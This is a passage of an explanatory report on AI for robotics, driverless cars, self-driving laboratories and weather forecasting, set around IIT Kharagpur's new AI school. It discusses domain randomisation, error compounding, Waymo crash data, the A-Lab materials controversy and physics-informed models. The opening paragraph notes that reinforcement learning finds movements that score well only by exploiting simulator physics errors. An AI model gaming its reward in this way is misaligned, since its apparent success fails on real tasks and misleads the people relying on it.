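where *μ* is the friction coefficient and *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared. At 1 metre per second, the block slides 17 cm if *μ* is 0.3, as in the simulator. If the real table is smoother, with *μ* at 0.2, it slides 25.5 cm and misses by 8.5 cm. Reinforcement learning can make this worse, because it tends to find whatever movement earns the highest score in the simulator, including movements that only work thanks to an error in the physics.

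The usual remedy is domain randomisation. The simulator picks new values for friction, weights, delays and lighting at the start of each attempt, and the policy is trained to get the best average score across them. With friction anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, no single push moves the block to the mark every time. The robot does better if it stays in contact with the block and tracks the block's movement, which also works on the real table.

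In 2019, OpenAI used this method to train a robot hand to turn a Rubik's Cube. The simulator varied the physics more widely as the network improved. The real hand solved 60% of the cubes that needed 15 turns and 20% of the hardest ones, which needed 26. A hand-written program chose the turns, and the network learned only how to make them.

The real machine may fall outside the ranges if they are too narrow, while ranges that are too wide make the robot slow and cautious because it has to allow for conditions it will never meet. Engineers can narrow the ranges by measuring the real machine, much as a digital twin re-estimates an unknown coefficient. Kharagpur's mechanical engineers could help the AI department directly, because a good measurement of friction reduces the variation the network has to handle.

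### World models

A world model learns from examples, often video, to predict what happens next, whereas an ordinary simulator calculates it from equations that people wrote. Given the current camera image and a planned movement, the model might produce pictures of the next few seconds. This is attractive for cloth, food and crowded kitchens, where good equations are hard to write.

A robot can plan with a world model by predicting the results of several possible movements and choosing the best. It can also practise inside the model, as it would in a simulator.

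π0.7 uses a world model in a simpler way. A separate network, which its developers adapted from an image-editing model, takes the current view and the next instruction and draws what the scene should look like once the robot has carried it out. The VLA then has to find the movements that lead from the present picture to the drawn one. This is easier than working from words, because "open the fridge door" doesn't specify how to hold the handle. The system draws new pictures every four seconds, or sooner if the instruction changes. In training, only a quarter of the examples in each batch included such pictures.

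The pictures mattered most where robot data was missing. The training data showed robots moving food from a fridge to a microwave but never back. When the team asked for the reverse, the pictures were critical to success. The image model was trained on enough internet data to draw food inside a fridge, even though no robot in the training data had put any there.

DYNA-2, which its makers call a "world-action model", combines the two kinds of prediction more closely. Such models are based on the idea that a network that has learned how scenes change has already learned much of what it needs to act.

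World models, like simulators, can differ from reality. If the model wrongly predicts that objects stick to the gripper on contact, a robot that practises inside it will learn to touch things without gripping them. Errors also build up, because each predicted picture becomes the starting point for the next. Pictures also leave out properties such as weight. Two identical-looking boxes may weigh 1 kg and 10 kg, and a camera can't show the difference until the robot lifts one. Force sensors and some explicit physics would help, which is an argument for the combination that Kharagpur is proposing.

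### Why long tasks are hard

A robot can be very good at each step and still fail at the whole job. If every step has to succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of completing *n* steps is *pⁿ*. A robot completes 100 steps only 37% of the time if its success rate is 99% per step, compared with 90% if the rate is 99.9%.

The same arithmetic applies to the car parts. If 96% was the success rate for each bracket, a robot would fill a container of ten brackets without an error about 66% of the time. If it handled one bracket a minute, it would make about 19 errors in an eight-hour shift. According to 智东西, Chinese internet users commented under the announcement that the remaining 4% is what matters on an assembly line.

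But real errors are often not independent, because they may share a cause, such as a dirty camera. A robot might fail at 0.1% of steps on nine days out of ten, and at 9.1% on the tenth, when the lens is dirty. Its average failure rate is still 1%, but it completes the 100-step task about 81% of the time overall, because nearly all the failures fall on one day. Cleaning the lens would help this robot more than improving its network.

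Errors can also cause further errors, which makes the formula too optimistic. A cup that the robot puts down slightly off-centre is harder to pick up again. Robots that copy people are especially prone to this, because skilled demonstrators rarely make mistakes and so rarely show how to recover from them. After a small mistake, the robot sees a scene unlike those in its training and may make a bigger mistake. In theory, the number of mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length. It helps to train on recordings of failures and of people stepping in to correct a robot, and Ai and colleagues included both.

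The best defence is to notice a failure and try again. Suppose the robot that succeeds at 99% of steps notices nine out of ten failures and gets one more attempt each time. Its failure rate per step falls from 1% to about 0.11%, and it completes 100 steps 90% of the time instead of 37%. The "sense again" part of the loop is valuable for this reason, and Google DeepMind has therefore worked on models that judge from live video whether a step succeeded, as Hansen and Xu (2026) explained in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*. Retrying doesn't help when a failure can't be undone, such as when a robot drops a glass or a car hits someone.

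### Driverless cars and their safety record

Engineers describe how much of the driving a car does by itself with a scale from SAE International, a standards body:

- **Level 0:** a person drives, perhaps with warnings or emergency braking.
- **Level 1:** the car controls either steering or speed.
- **Level 2:** the car controls both, but the driver has to watch the road all the time.
- **Level 3:** the car drives itself in certain conditions, and a person must take over when it asks.
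- **Level 4:** the car drives itself within set areas and conditions, and can stop safely without help.
- **Level 5:** the car can drive anywhere that a person could.

The levels describe who is responsible for the driving, not how safe it is. A Level 4 taxi in a few well-mapped districts may be easier to build than a good Level 2 system that has to work on every road.

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, runs Level 4 taxis in several American cities. The best independent evidence on their safety comes from a July 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's cars therefore had about 64 crashes over a distance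 in which human drivers would have had about 203, so chance alone is very unlikely to explain the gap.

Waymo's advantage over human drivers varied between cities. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reported a crash rate 76% lower than for human drivers in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singled out Austin as an exception to the pattern. A national percentage is therefore a poor guide to how the cars would perform in a new city.

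Waymo's own figures, from September, cover more driving and look better still. Over 271 million miles without a driver, its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, according to Loupia (2026) in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) gave the reduction as 82%. Together, these figures imply about 185 injury crashes for Waymo against roughly 1,026 expected for human drivers. The gap was wider for crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reported that Waymo put the reduction in serious crashes at 95%.

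These comparisons depend on the human benchmark. Many minor crashes go unreported to the police, so researchers have to estimate the true number. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objected that crash data on driverless cars is much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. The mix of roads also matters, because cars on slow city streets have different crashes from cars on motorways. The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so it is easier to beat than a careful driver's record.

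None of these objections seems big enough to cancel a gap this large, especially since both the company and an outside body found one. The evidence is weaker for deaths. There are about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads, so average driving would lead to only about three deaths over Waymo's 271 million miles.

### Roads, farms and mines in India

Waymo's safety record doesn't transfer to India, because Level 4 safety figures apply only to the places and conditions where the cars drove. Traffic in Phoenix is very different from traffic in Kolkata, where cars share the road with motorcycles, auto-rickshaws, handcarts, pedestrians and cattle. Some roads have no lane markings, and drivers often ignore those that exist. Road crashes killed more than 170,000 people in India in 2023, and a little under half of them were riding two-wheelers.

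Indian traffic affects every step of a self-driving car's control loop. The vision system has to recognise vehicles that are rare in American data, such as a motorcycle carrying a family of four or a cart loaded with steel rods. State estimation has to track dozens of road users at once, many of them partly hidden. Planning is probably the hardest step, because drivers at a busy Indian junction edge forward and judge from one another's movements who will give way. A self-driving car may never move if it waits for a clear gap, but if it copies the drivers around it, it will take risks that a regulator might not accept.

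Farms and mines are more promising places to start, because the operator can limit who and what gets in the way. A tractor in an empty field can stop whenever its estimates are too uncertain, which a car on a busy road can't safely do. But Indian farms average only about one hectare, so large self-steering tractors designed for American fields would spend much of their time turning. Wheels also slip in mud. If they slip by 20%, a tractor moves only 80 metres when its wheels have turned far enough for 100, and any position estimate based on the wheels drifts badly. Underground mines have no satellite positioning, and dust blocks cameras and lasers. In both places, a model of how wheels grip the soil, or how rock breaks, could make up for some of the missing data.

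Kharagpur has people with relevant expertise. It teaches agricultural engineering, which was Vinod Gupta's subject, and it opened its centre for AI in mining in April. A student research group builds self-driving ground vehicles and has entered them in an international competition in the United States. Prabhat Kumar Mishra's control group is the closest fit in the AI department, but IIT Kharagpur mentions no robot or vehicle built by any of the department's four research groups. The institute's nearest working example of the whole loop is the welding machine, which other departments developed.

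The school wouldn't have to train a large robot model from scratch. In October, Physical Intelligence offered outside developers its latest models, which they can adapt by uploading data from their own robots (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). Two of its older models, π0 and π0.5, are free to download. Multiverse Computing has since shrunk π0.5 by 60% so that it runs on a small computer with 8 GB of memory, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI*. On one public benchmark, the smaller version scored 30.8% and the original 20.5%. Both scores are low, but a student can now try out a VLA without a large cluster of graphics chips.

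The larger costs are robots, technicians and people to record demonstrations. Xiaomi, Google and Physical Intelligence can outspend Kharagpur many times over on household and factory tasks. The Chinese AI companies DeepSeek and Moonshot are also entering the field, according to a Financial Times report summarised by AIAIAI.FYI. Few of these companies are likely to record what happens when a small tractor slips in a wet paddy field in West Bengal. A school with ₹7 crore a year to spend could afford a few hundred hours of such recordings, with measurements of the soil and the forces on the wheels.

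## AI for science and for running experiments

An automated laboratory combines three areas on Kharagpur's list: scientific AI, advanced sensing and AI-enabled experimentation. It senses, decides and acts, as does a tractor that corrects for slipping wheels, but its purpose is to find something out. PTI's report, as carried by Business Standard, names all three areas without defining them.

Scientific AI includes general language models, which scientists use to write code and analyse results, and specialised models such as AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shape of a protein. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) counted more than 2,600 specialised models and found that the two kinds are used for mostly different tasks. Advanced sensing means measuring something new, or using software to get more information from an existing measurement.

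Scientific AI, advanced sensing and AI-enabled experimentation form a cycle. Suppose a chemist wants a better battery material. An instrument measures how well a sample conducts, a model uses the results so far to predict how untested recipes would perform, a program picks the next recipe, and a robot makes it. The instrument then measures the new sample. A laboratory that does all this by itself is called a self-driving laboratory.

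Many laboratories now use language models to turn the chosen recipe into commands for particular machines, which saves a lot of programming. But *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that a wrong command can damage equipment, waste scarce materials or create a safety hazard.

A laboratory can also automate only part of the cycle. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a robot that dispenses liquids according to a fixed script and can't adapt with a program that picks experiments for a person to carry out. A university with little money can start with the program. A system can also combine sensing and choosing without handling samples. On NASA's Perseverance rover, the PIXL instrument measures the composition of Martian rock, identifies interesting points as the data comes in, and measures them for longer.

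### How a program chooses the next experiment

The most common method is probably Bayesian optimisation. It suits slow or expensive experiments because it is designed to find a good recipe in as few tests as possible. After each test, it updates a model that predicts the result of every untested recipe and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction.

The model usually assumes that similar recipes give similar results. Say a chemist expects any furnace temperature to give a yield of 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. A test at 800°C then gives 66%. If *ρ* is the assumed correlation between the yield at 800°C and the yield at another temperature, and the measurement is exact, then

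new prediction = 50 + *ρ* × (66 − 50)

new uncertainty = 10 × √(1 − *ρ*²)

The model predicts 64.4 ± 4.4 at 820°C, where *ρ* is 0.9, and 53.2 ± 9.8 at 950°C, where *ρ* is only 0.2. The chemist has learned a lot from the test about nearby temperatures but very little about distant ones. With more results, the program does the same calculation using matrices.

Next, the program scores the options. A simple rule adds one standard deviation to each prediction:

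| Recipe | Predicted yield | Score | Chance of a yield above 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70 ± 2 | 72 | 0.6% |
| Second | 65 ± 10 | 75 | 16% |
| Third | 60 ± 5 | 65 | 0.1% |

The rule picks the second recipe, although the first has the higher predicted yield. The first will almost certainly yield about 70, while the second may well be worse but is the only one with a realistic chance of being much better. If the second yields 58, the chemist has lost one test and can go back to the first.

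The choice depends on how heavily the rule weights uncertainty. If it adds only half a standard deviation, the scores are 71, 70 and 62.5, so the first recipe scores highest. The first two recipes tie when the rule adds 0.625 standard deviations. A chemist who has to deliver a product after one more test should ignore the uncertainty and choose the first recipe, which has a predicted value of 70. Someone with fifty tests left can use some of them to try less certain recipes.

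Real experiments also differ in cost and danger. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) gives a more general rule, which in words is

score = expected value + *η* × information − *λ* × cost − *κ* × risk

Information here means how much the result should reduce uncertainty about the question under study. The three Greek letters are weights that people have to set. If the second recipe needs an expensive ingredient and the chemist counts that as a penalty of 4 points, its score falls to 71 and the first recipe ranks higher again. The formula makes the trade-offs explicit, but the laboratory still has to decide how many points of yield a burnt-out furnace is worth.

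### Sensors that infer what they can't measure directly

All of this assumes that the measurements are right. Many modern sensors measure one thing and use a trained model to infer another. Kharagpur's welding system infers the strength of a joint this way, and the team could check its estimates by cutting up the welds.

Medical tests also need checking. Suman Chakraborty, the institute's director, has worked on low-cost diagnostics, including COVIRAP, a portable coronavirus test from 2020 that reports its results through a phone app. Researchers usually check such a test by running it and an established laboratory method on the same samples, then counting how many infected people test positive and how many healthy people test negative.

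Checking is harder when nobody has an independent answer to compare with. X-ray diffraction, which chemists use to identify crystals, can put them in this position. The instrument fires X-rays at a powder and records how strongly they come out at each angle. Layers of atoms a distance *d* apart produce a peak at the angle *θ* where

*λ* = 2*d* sin *θ*

and *λ* is the wavelength. With the usual copper source, *λ* is 0.154 nanometres, so a peak at *θ* = 15° means that the layers are about 0.30 nanometres apart. Each crystal gives a pattern of many peaks, rather like a fingerprint, and a mixture gives overlapping fingerprints.

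A trained model can compare the pattern with thousands of known ones and estimate which compounds are present and in what proportions. Rietveld refinement then calculates the full pattern that a proposed structure would produce and adjusts details of the structure, such as the atomic spacing, until the calculated pattern fits the measured one as closely as possible. A good fit is evidence for the structure, but not proof, because different structures can produce almost the same pattern. This ambiguity caused many problems for the best-known self-driving laboratory.

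### The A-Lab and its 41 new materials

The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California makes inorganic powders. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy et al., 2023) originally reported that the lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. The targets came from databases of materials that physicists had predicted to be stable.

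For each target, a model trained on published syntheses proposed up to five recipes, based on how chemists had made similar materials. A second model suggested the temperature. Robots mixed and heated the powders, ground up the product and put it in the diffraction instrument. Trained models then analyzed the diffraction pattern. If less than half of the product was the target, another program proposed new recipes.

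That program relied on chemistry rather than ordinary Bayesian optimisation. In particular, it used the ideas that powders tend to react two at a time and that a reaction stalls if an intermediate product has little energy left to release. For one calcium iron phosphate, it found a route whose last step released 77 units of energy instead of 8, and the yield rose by about 70%. It also kept a record of the reactions already observed, which let it rule out up to 80% of the possible recipes.

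In March 2024, Leeman, Liu and colleagues concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They examined 43 compounds, including two that had needed human help. Some of the diffraction fits were very poor, and in other cases known compounds explained the pattern better.

The biggest problem was disorder. In a crystal made from a mixture of table salt and potassium chloride, for example, sodium and potassium atoms share the same type of position at random. The prediction databases can't represent a position shared by two elements, so they list only ordered versions, with each element in its own place. Leeman and colleagues judged that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably disordered versions of the predicted compounds, and that chemists already knew about these disordered versions.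 Ordering often adds small peaks to the diffraction pattern, but they may be too weak to detect if the two elements have similar numbers of electrons.

They also argued that the A-Lab should have checked whether known materials could explain the pattern, not just whether it fitted the target, because looking only for evidence that fits the target will usually turn some up.

A little over two years after the original paper, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues withdrew the claim of novelty in *Author Correction*, explaining that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. They removed one compound that had mistakenly been included in the training data and re-analysed the remaining 40 successes by hand. They confirmed 36 and called four inconclusive, which makes the corrected score 36 out of 57.

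The two sides still disagree about some identifications, but part of the dispute is about what counts as making the target. Szymanski and colleagues accept a partly disordered version as a success. By that standard, the A-Lab could have made most of its targets without discovering anything new. That would still be a good result for a robot that works from predictions, but a much less exciting one.

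In the corrected paper, recipes based on earlier publications produced 30 of the 36 compounds, and the closed loop, which learned from failed attempts, added only six. Of the 353 recipes the A-Lab tried, 30% worked. It also couldn't grind a half-reacted sample and heat it again, which is routine for a chemist. When people did this by hand, they made two more of the target compounds.

Later searches for new materials have had the same problem. In *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (2025), researchers made 7 of 16 predicted compounds and got a related structure in two more cases. Six of these nine matched or resembled structures already in the main crystal database. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026) recommends fitting both an ordered and a disordered model to each pattern before choosing between them.

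The A-Lab now has human experts check its software's analyses. For *The Precursor Genome* (2026), a dataset of 1,035 samples, software analysed the diffraction patterns and experts graded the reliability of each analysis. In *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis* (November 2026), experts had the final say and redid the analysis themselves if they disagreed with the software.

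### What self-driving laboratories can do now

The largest recent demonstration is in biology, where OpenAI connected GPT-5, one of its language models, to an automated laboratory run by the American company Ginkgo Bioworks. The model designed experiments to lower the cost of making a protein in a test tube, using cell machinery instead of living cells. According to R&D World, the system ran 36,000 experiments in six months, or about 200 a day, and cut the cost to $422 per gram. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports a 40% saving over the best previous method, which implies an earlier cost of about $700 per gram. The amount of protein per litre rose by 27%.

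That is a solid gain on a problem people had already worked on. But the protein was a standard fluorescent benchmark, and a recipe that works for it may not work for a drug. Fluorescence is also easy to measure, so this laboratory avoided the A-Lab's main difficulty.

Other systems do well with far fewer tests. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes a language model that sets up and supervises Bayesian optimisation. The optimiser does the repetitive work, and the language model intervenes only when something needs interpretation or the plan has to change. The system raised the yield of a chemical reaction from 30% to 59% in five days and 23 experiments. The campaign used much less starting material than one directed by people, and it cost less even though running the language model was expensive.

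In another test, the goal was a surface on which water drops meet the solid at an angle of 65°, within 1°. A measurement failed partway through, and the system detected and corrected the fault. It reduced the angle from 71.4° to 67.8°, narrowly missing the target. Detecting the fault may matter more than the result, because an optimiser that relies on a faulty camera can rate good recipes as bad and avoid them from then on.

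Experiments have also become faster. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) reports that one team tested 30 catalysts for converting carbon dioxide in two hours. The A-Lab works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to Sisson's *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (2026). But the lab still needs people. When a rack jams or a sample spills at night, a graduate student gets an alert, looks through the lab's cameras and tries to fix the problem remotely.

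Xu and colleagues propose comparing such systems by whether the robot did the experiment it was told to do, whether the result changed the program's predictions or its next experiment, and whether the records support the scientific claim. In 2023, the A-Lab did fairly well on the first two and badly on the third. A single figure for speed or success hides these differences, because a low yield may come from a bad recipe or a blocked pipette.

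### Where the bottleneck is

If AI makes ideas easier to generate but experiments stay slow, untested ideas should pile up. To see whether this was happening, Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. The scientists also said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research.

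Hall reported in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% of the scientists surveyed said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years. But later stages include more than laboratory work. Gamble (2026) reported in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* that nearly a quarter of the scientists said physical experiments or data collection were what held them back, rising to about a third in the physical sciences and engineering.

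Of those who save time with AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. For someone who saves seven hours a week, that is more than an hour and 45 minutes.

A separate study of ChatGPT use is consistent with the idea that AI helps scientists more with desk work than with lab work. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists and found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's messages.

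Faster robots won't necessarily clear a research group's backlog, because people may not be able to check the results fast enough. Suppose a group has 20 ideas a month and can test 20. AI raises the number of ideas to 30, so the backlog of untested ideas grows by 10 a month and reaches 120 after a year. The group then buys a robot that can run 60 tests a month, which is enough to test every new idea. But its one diffraction expert can check only 25 results a month, so the new ideas alone add five unchecked results each month.

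The A-Lab's dataset contains 1,950 analyses. An expert who spent ten minutes grading each one would need 325 hours, or about eight working weeks.

### Is this a reason to teach automation?

The survey gives some support to Kharagpur's plan to include AI-enabled experimentation. Many scientists have a growing backlog. Engineers and physical scientists, whom the school wants to attract, are more likely than scientists in general to be held back by experiments or data collection.

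However, it is weak evidence for buying a lot of robots. Hall notes that the respondents came from online panels, so heavy users of AI may be overrepresented. None of them worked in India, where a research assistant costs less and the real constraint may be access to a good instrument. Even in the physical sciences and engineering, about two thirds named some other bottleneck. Some of the untested hypotheses may also not be worth testing. Codreanu told Gamble that the study didn't examine their quality, and about half the scientists said AI nudged them towards safer projects.

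James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University, told Hall that existing automated laboratories can mostly handle only some kinds of chemistry and can be prohibitively expensive. A school with ₹35 crore can't compete with the facilities at Carnegie Mellon University or the University of Toronto. Carnegie Mellon's shared facility has more than 80 major instruments in 60,000 square feet, according to *The convergent laboratory*, and Toronto has 50 self-driving laboratories, according to the Acceleration Consortium's *Impact Report*.

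Teaching the method is much cheaper. *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026) describes a small system built from a commercial laboratory robot and an instrument that measures how much light a liquid absorbs. The robot mixes dyes to match a target colour. It completed six runs of 48 rounds each in a little over 24 hours, or about five minutes a round, without anyone having to touch it. A language model matched the target in fewer rounds than Bayesian optimisation did, perhaps because its training had covered colour mixing.

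There is a stronger case for teaching people to design experiments and check results than for teaching them to operate robots. The A-Lab's robots worked well enough in 2023. Its serious mistakes were in interpreting the diffraction patterns and deciding what counted as new, and it took solid-state chemists to find them. An instructor could teach some of this with a dye-mixing robot by secretly miscalibrating its light sensor and asking students to work out why the colours were wrong.

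## Would scientific knowledge make AI more reliable?

Suman Chakraborty's case for the new school rests on an idea that the A-Lab's mistakes support: algorithms need people who know the science. Business Standard carried only a short version of it. With the missing steps filled in, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. In safety-critical uses, somebody has to be able to answer for what an AI system does.
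2. That is hard when the system is a black box.
3. Building scientific knowledge into the system makes it more accurate and easier to explain.
4. So professionals should combine algorithms with the science of their own field.

The institute wants AI that is reliable, explainable and responsible, and says that safety-critical uses also need robustness. These words mean different things. A furnace controller is reliable if it keeps the temperature within limits as often as its makers promised, under the conditions they expected. It is robust if it still does so when something changes, such as the type of fuel. It is explainable if an engineer can find out the real reason it cut the gas. "Responsible" describes people more than machines, because somebody decided that the controller was fit for use and must answer for that decision if a worker gets burnt.

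A simple thermostat is easy to explain but not robust, because it fails when one sensor breaks. A system can also be reliable without being explainable. In hurricane forecasting, for example, learned models now compete with models built on physics.

### A hurricane model that learned from data

Conventional hurricane models use supercomputers to solve the equations for moving air and heat, as eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) explains. Google DeepMind's model instead learned from nearly 20 terabytes of data about the global atmosphere and the records of nearly 5,000 past storms, according to the company's *WeatherNext* (2026). It takes the current state of the atmosphere, predicts the state a few hours later, and repeats this step to forecast up to 15 days ahead. One forecast takes less than a minute on one of Google's chips, so forecasters can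 look at 1,000 possible versions of each storm.

In tests on storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's three-day forecasts were as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The US National Hurricane Center started using it for official forecasts in 2025. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, told Meszaros (2026) for *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that by the end of that Atlantic season it was one of the best models for predicting a storm's path and strength.

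Isaias, the first Atlantic hurricane of 2026, came in October. Conventional models initially predicted it would head towards Louisiana, while Google DeepMind's model predicted from the start that it would hit the part of Florida where it came ashore. Michael Lowry, a hurricane expert in Miami, told Meszaros that Google DeepMind's was "by far and away, the best performing computer model that we've ever seen".

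The center still doesn't rely on one model. Dan Brown, its operations chief, told AFP that individual models can "wildly flip" their predictions from one run to the next, so specialists decide which ones to trust and blend them. They also study live data from aircraft and satellites. This is close to what Chakraborty wants from professionals, but the scientific knowledge is in the forecaster's head, not in the model.

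The model contains little explicit physics. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) describes how a closely related model, WeatherNext 2, was trained to minimise a score that compares its forecast probabilities with what happened. The score does not penalise forecasts that break physical laws, whereas the training of a physics-informed network does.

WeatherNext 2 relies on physics through its data. It trained first on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics model, and then on the starting conditions of Europe's main physics-based forecast. It also starts its own forecasts from those conditions. The hurricane results therefore show that a network can forecast storms well without built-in equations, but not that anyone could have forecast them this well without physics.

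### Weather beyond the records

Equations should help most with events unlike anything in the training data, because the laws of motion still hold in record-breaking weather. In 2025, Sun and colleagues tested how an AI weather model, FourCastNet, handles such events by retraining it without any cyclones of categories 3 to 5. It still forecast ordinary weather well but couldn't forecast category 5 storms. When they removed the strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model kept some skill at forecasting them there, so it had applied some of what it learned from other basins.

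In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026), Zhang and colleagues compared three leading AI models with Europe's high-resolution physics model. The AI models predicted too few record-breaking weather events, and their errors were larger when records were broken by wider margins.

Part of the problem is that these models output a single number, which their training usually pushes towards the average of the likely outcomes. Suppose the record high is 40°C, and tomorrow's high has an 80% chance of being 38°C and a 20% chance of being 43°C. Training would reward the model for predicting the average, 39°C, which is 4°C too low whenever the record is broken. A forecast of a 20% chance of a record would be much more useful.

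Newer AI models estimate probabilities by producing many different forecasts, known as an ensemble. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two of these models with the European physics ensemble for 2022. Between 39% and 45% of record temperatures were higher than every forecast in the physics ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2, one of the AI models. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics ensemble's share to between 9% and 16%, but the AI models still did better on scores that also count false alarms.

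Van Velthoven and colleagues, who also used data from 2022, found that AI's advantage on heat grew as records were broken by wider margins. Its advantage on wind shrank for the biggest records and for longer forecasts.

Rankings also depend on how researchers score the forecasts. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, returned to single-number forecasts. The physics model tended to do better when they looked only at cases where a record was broken. It predicted records more often, so it missed fewer but raised more false alarms, which that method doesn't count. The AI models generally did better on scores that covered every case. Zhang also led the earlier study.

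The evidence on cyclones has also become more favourable to AI. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that one early model, Pangu-Weather, predicted typhoon tracks better than physics models overall but did badly on rare sudden turns. By November 2026, Brown thought AI models were good at quickly predicting shifts in the winds that steer a storm. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026), which covered 178 cyclones, found that two operational AI models outperformed the physics ensemble by a larger margin near cyclones than across the globe.

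Storm strength remains harder to forecast. Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* that AI models persistently underestimate it. They addressed the problem with more machine learning rather than more physics.

### Mixing equations with learning

NeuralGCM, which Kochkov and colleagues published in 2024, combines a conventional solver with a neural network. The solver calculates how air moves around the globe on a coarse grid, and the network adds the effects of processes too small for the grid, such as clouds. The researchers trained the network while it was connected to the solver, so it learned to improve the combined forecast.

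NeuralGCM forecast the weather up to ten days ahead about as well as the best purely learned models of its time. Given sea temperatures, it could also simulate decades of climate. But it didn't extrapolate to a much warmer world, presumably because its neural network had learned about clouds only from the recent climate. The equations in the rest of the model could not make up for the missing data.

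*Tianmu-TC* (2026), a newer cyclone model with physical constraints, predicted storm tracks clearly better than NeuralGCM. It also had smaller errors than GenCast, a purely learned model, on storm strength and on tracks overall, though not at 24 hours for tracks. However, Tianmu-TC is designed specifically for cyclones, while the other two are general weather models, and that may explain its advantage.

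*A synergistic approach* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) used atmospheric dynamics to choose the small differences between an AI model's starting conditions, without changing how the model forecasts. The resulting ensemble predicted cyclone tracks better than the European physics ensemble. Isolating the value of built-in physics would require training the same network on the same data with and without the physics.

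### The bitter lesson and its limits

The hurricane results fit an argument in "The Bitter Lesson" (2019), an essay by reinforcement learning pioneer Rich Sutton. Sutton argued that general methods that exploit more computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers began by programming in what experts knew. This helped for a while, but progress slowed, and large-scale search or learning overtook this approach as computing became cheaper. Sutton called the lesson bitter because researchers had invested so much in the approach that lost.

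The same year, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that the winning systems contain plenty of human knowledge too. For example, people who design image-recognition networks often build in the assumption that a cat is still a cat when it moves to another part of the picture, so the network doesn't have to learn this.

Sutton's lesson also depends on having enough data. Weather researchers have decades of records for the whole planet, while Kharagpur's welding team had 42 welds. Scientific knowledge is far more useful when data is that scarce. Suppose an engineer has only two readings from the chemical tank, 1 at the start and 0.607 at *t* = 0.5. A straight line through them predicts 0.21 at *t* = 1 and an impossible negative amount, −0.57, at *t* = 2. An engineer who knows that the chemical decays in proportion to the amount left would predict 0.37 and 0.14 from the same readings.

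Collecting more data isn't always an option, because failures can do too much damage. A surgical robot can't learn from thousands of botched operations. It can practise in a simulator, but somebody has to build the mechanics of tissue into it. Built-in knowledge also has risks, since a wrong coefficient introduces errors into the model and physics-informed networks can be hard to train.

Even a field with a lot of data may need physics if its questions go beyond that data. The AI department's climate group faces this problem with its planned simulations of global climate change. Nobody has measurements from a world three degrees warmer than today's, so the group has a better reason to use equations than a team forecasting next week's weather does.

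### Does physics make a model easier to explain?

The second step of Chakraborty's argument, that black boxes are hard to hold to account, is open to dispute. The philosopher Alex John London pointed out in 2019 that doctors prescribe drugs whose workings they don't fully understand. They used aspirin for about 70 years before anyone discovered its mechanism. Good trials can justify using a drug or an AI system even if nobody can explain how it works, and its maker can still be liable for harm. An explanation matters more after an accident, when investigators need to find the cause, or in conditions that nobody tested.

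The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin took a stricter view in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead* (2019). Many explanation tools approximate a black box with a simpler model. Unless the simpler model always matches the black box, in which case nobody needs the black box, some explanations are wrong and the user can't tell which.

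Rudin's alternative is a model that people can read directly. In one example, a few short rules about age, sex and past offences predicted whether someone would be arrested again about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score used in American courts. Such models work best with tables of meaningful facts. Readable rules are much harder to write for the millions of pixels from a robot's camera.

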